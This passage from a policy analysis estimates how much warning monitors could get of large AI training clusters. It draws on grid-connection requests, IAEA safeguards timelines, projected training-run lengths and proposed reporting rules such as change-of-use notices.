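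A month saved in the response is worth exactly as much as a month saved in recognition. A cluster gives enough warning if:

training start ≥ recognition date + response time

Only the sum on the right matters. With the 50/25/25 mix and recognition in month 12, a three-month response is fast enough for 64% of clusters and a 12-month response for 50%. With recognition in month 1, the figures rise to 96% and 67%. States could therefore gain warning by agreeing in advance on who can request an inspection and how soon the other side must admit inspectors.

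### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. Its 2001 safeguards glossary gives target times for detecting a diversion:

- one month for material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, such as highly enriched uranium, or plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel
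- three months for such material when it still contains substantial amounts of fission products (radioactive by-products of a reactor), such as plutonium in used fuel
- one year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium

These targets apply unless the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. They are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA's 2022 glossary estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for used fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

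A monitor of AI clusters could likewise assume that the chips are ready and set its deadlines by the work a company still has to do. Training could start within days or weeks in a finished hall that is waiting for power, so the monitor might check such sites every month. A conversion takes four to eight months, which suggests a check every three months. A yearly check would be enough for bare land, where a build takes more than a year.

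The comparison fails partly because the IAEA's targets limit the time between a violation and its detection, while warning time runs from detection to the start of training. Meeting a target also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the state. A state with plutonium metal could finish a weapon's components in ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month target expired, although it would still have to assemble them.

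Nuclear inspectors also start from a declared stock of material that they can measure. They use an amount such as 8 kg of plutonium as the threshold for a possible weapon, and design their checks around known error rates. The 2001 glossary gives detection probabilities of 90% for a "high" level and 20% for a "low" one, with false alarms usually limited to 5% or less. Nobody has measured either rate for grid requests, and speculative applications make the false-alarm rate much higher than 5%. Missing plutonium also needs an explanation, while AI data centers are legal and a request for 500 MW usually just means that a company is trying to build one.

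### The end of the training run as a second deadline

A monitor that misses the start of training may still be able to act before the run finishes:

time until the run ends = warning time + length of the run

In *longest training run*, Epoch AI finds that the time spent training leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that waits can start with better algorithms and chips. If progress multiplies the value of a given budget by *G* each year, the best run length in years is:

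1 / ln *G*

Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Multiplying these gives *G* = 4.05, which implies a run length of 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median, which has a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

On this trend, the longest runs reach the limit in about May 2027. At the same growth rate, the largest runs five months earlier, in December 2026, would last about seven and a half months. This is an extrapolation from data on 38 models, so an actual run could be considerably shorter.

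With a run of that length, the monitor has 11.5 months before training ends in the fast-track example, but only six weeks in the on-site example. For the spread of dates used earlier, with recognition in month 12 and the 50/25/25 mix, the share of clusters with at least six months of warning rises from 59% to 71%.

Faster progress would shorten this extra time. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the formula would give a best run length of 4.8 months. The on-site run would then finish more than a month before the monitor recognized the request.

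The end of the training run is also a weaker deadline than the start, because a partly trained model may already be useful when someone stops the run, and the company could copy its last saved version and continue training elsewhere. A monitor should treat the start of training as its main deadline and use the end to decide whether a late response is still worthwhile. It can't wait for the company to announce the model, because announcements often come weeks or months after training ends, as Epoch AI notes in *gpu frontier lifespan*.

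### Which reporting rules would add the most warning

Four changes could help: faster publication, disclosure of individual sites, lower size thresholds, and reports when a site with an existing connection changes its use. How much each would help depends on which clusters the monitor currently misses.

In a hypothetical set of 100 clusters, 80 file large-load requests and get power in the 50/25/25 mix. Another 15 are conversions that reuse an existing connection, and five are too small for the large-load process. The monitor waits eight months for a readable record and takes four more to interpret it, so it recognizes requests in month 12. It gets no useful warning of the 20 clusters that don't file requests.

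| Rule | Assumed effect | Clusters with at least 6 months of warning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 48 |
| Faster publication | Recognition in month 5 | 56 |
| Site-level disclosure | Recognition in month 9 | 51 |
| Both of the above | Recognition in month 2 | 63 |
| Lower threshold | The five small clusters file requests | 50 |
| Change-of-use reports | Operators report conversions 200 days before work starts | 63 |
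| All four | All the effects above | 82 |

Faster publication adds more warning than site-level disclosure here only because the monitor can already find individual sites in other records. Where the only public records are regional totals, site-level disclosure has to come first, because publishing the totals sooner would not identify any cluster.

New US rules mostly improve statistics. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) started three voluntary pilot surveys of data center energy use in March. It has since proposed a yearly national survey of data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt would run fewer than 800 H100s, so the survey would cover very small clusters. But the EIA would collect data on the previous year and publish only totals, so the survey would give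 no warning of a new site.

A registry of individual loads could be more useful. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says FERC approved a rule under which utilities in PJM's region report loads of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. The registry will help a monitor only if the monitor can read the entries and utilities have to add each load well before it is energized. The report also says Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) identifies the bill as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

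Better tracking of what happens to each project would also help, though it wouldn't make the first record appear any sooner. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the US Department of Energy has urged regulators to continuously track whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled. The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but monitors could use the same data to calculate the actual completion rate.

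Lower thresholds add little in the example because few of the clusters are small. Texas may be able to lower its threshold without a new law, since the Texas Legislature's committee text of Senate Bill 6 sets it at 75 MW and lets the utility commission choose a lower one if necessary. But a lower threshold also brings in more factories and ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as smaller sites become a concern, finding hidden ones becomes unworkable before other parts of enforcement do, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them to check.

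Change-of-use reports have a nuclear precedent. States must tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, and later about relevant changes in how it operates. Draft nuclear safeguards rules from the UK government would require an operator to declare a change in a facility's purpose as soon as it decides to make one, and to submit the final design at least 200 days before work starts. The same notice period would give 11 to 15 months of warning for an AI conversion that takes four to eight months, if the monitor read the report immediately.

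Most of that gain comes from the 200 days. If operators reported a conversion only when they decided on it and started work at once, and the monitor took a month to read each report, about four of the 15 conversions would give six months of warning. Companies would probably resist the longer notice. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what delays cost, a 200-day delay would cost a 100 MW data center about $270 million, although a company that planned its conversions early enough would lose less.

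Even with all four rules, the monitor gets less than six months' warning of 18 of the 100 clusters. All 18 are in existing buildings and start running on on-site power before the monitor has time to act on the grid request. Extending the change-of-use rule to any large building that a company converts for AI chips, whatever its power source, would cover these sites. Such a rule would have required a report on xAI's first Memphis cluster.
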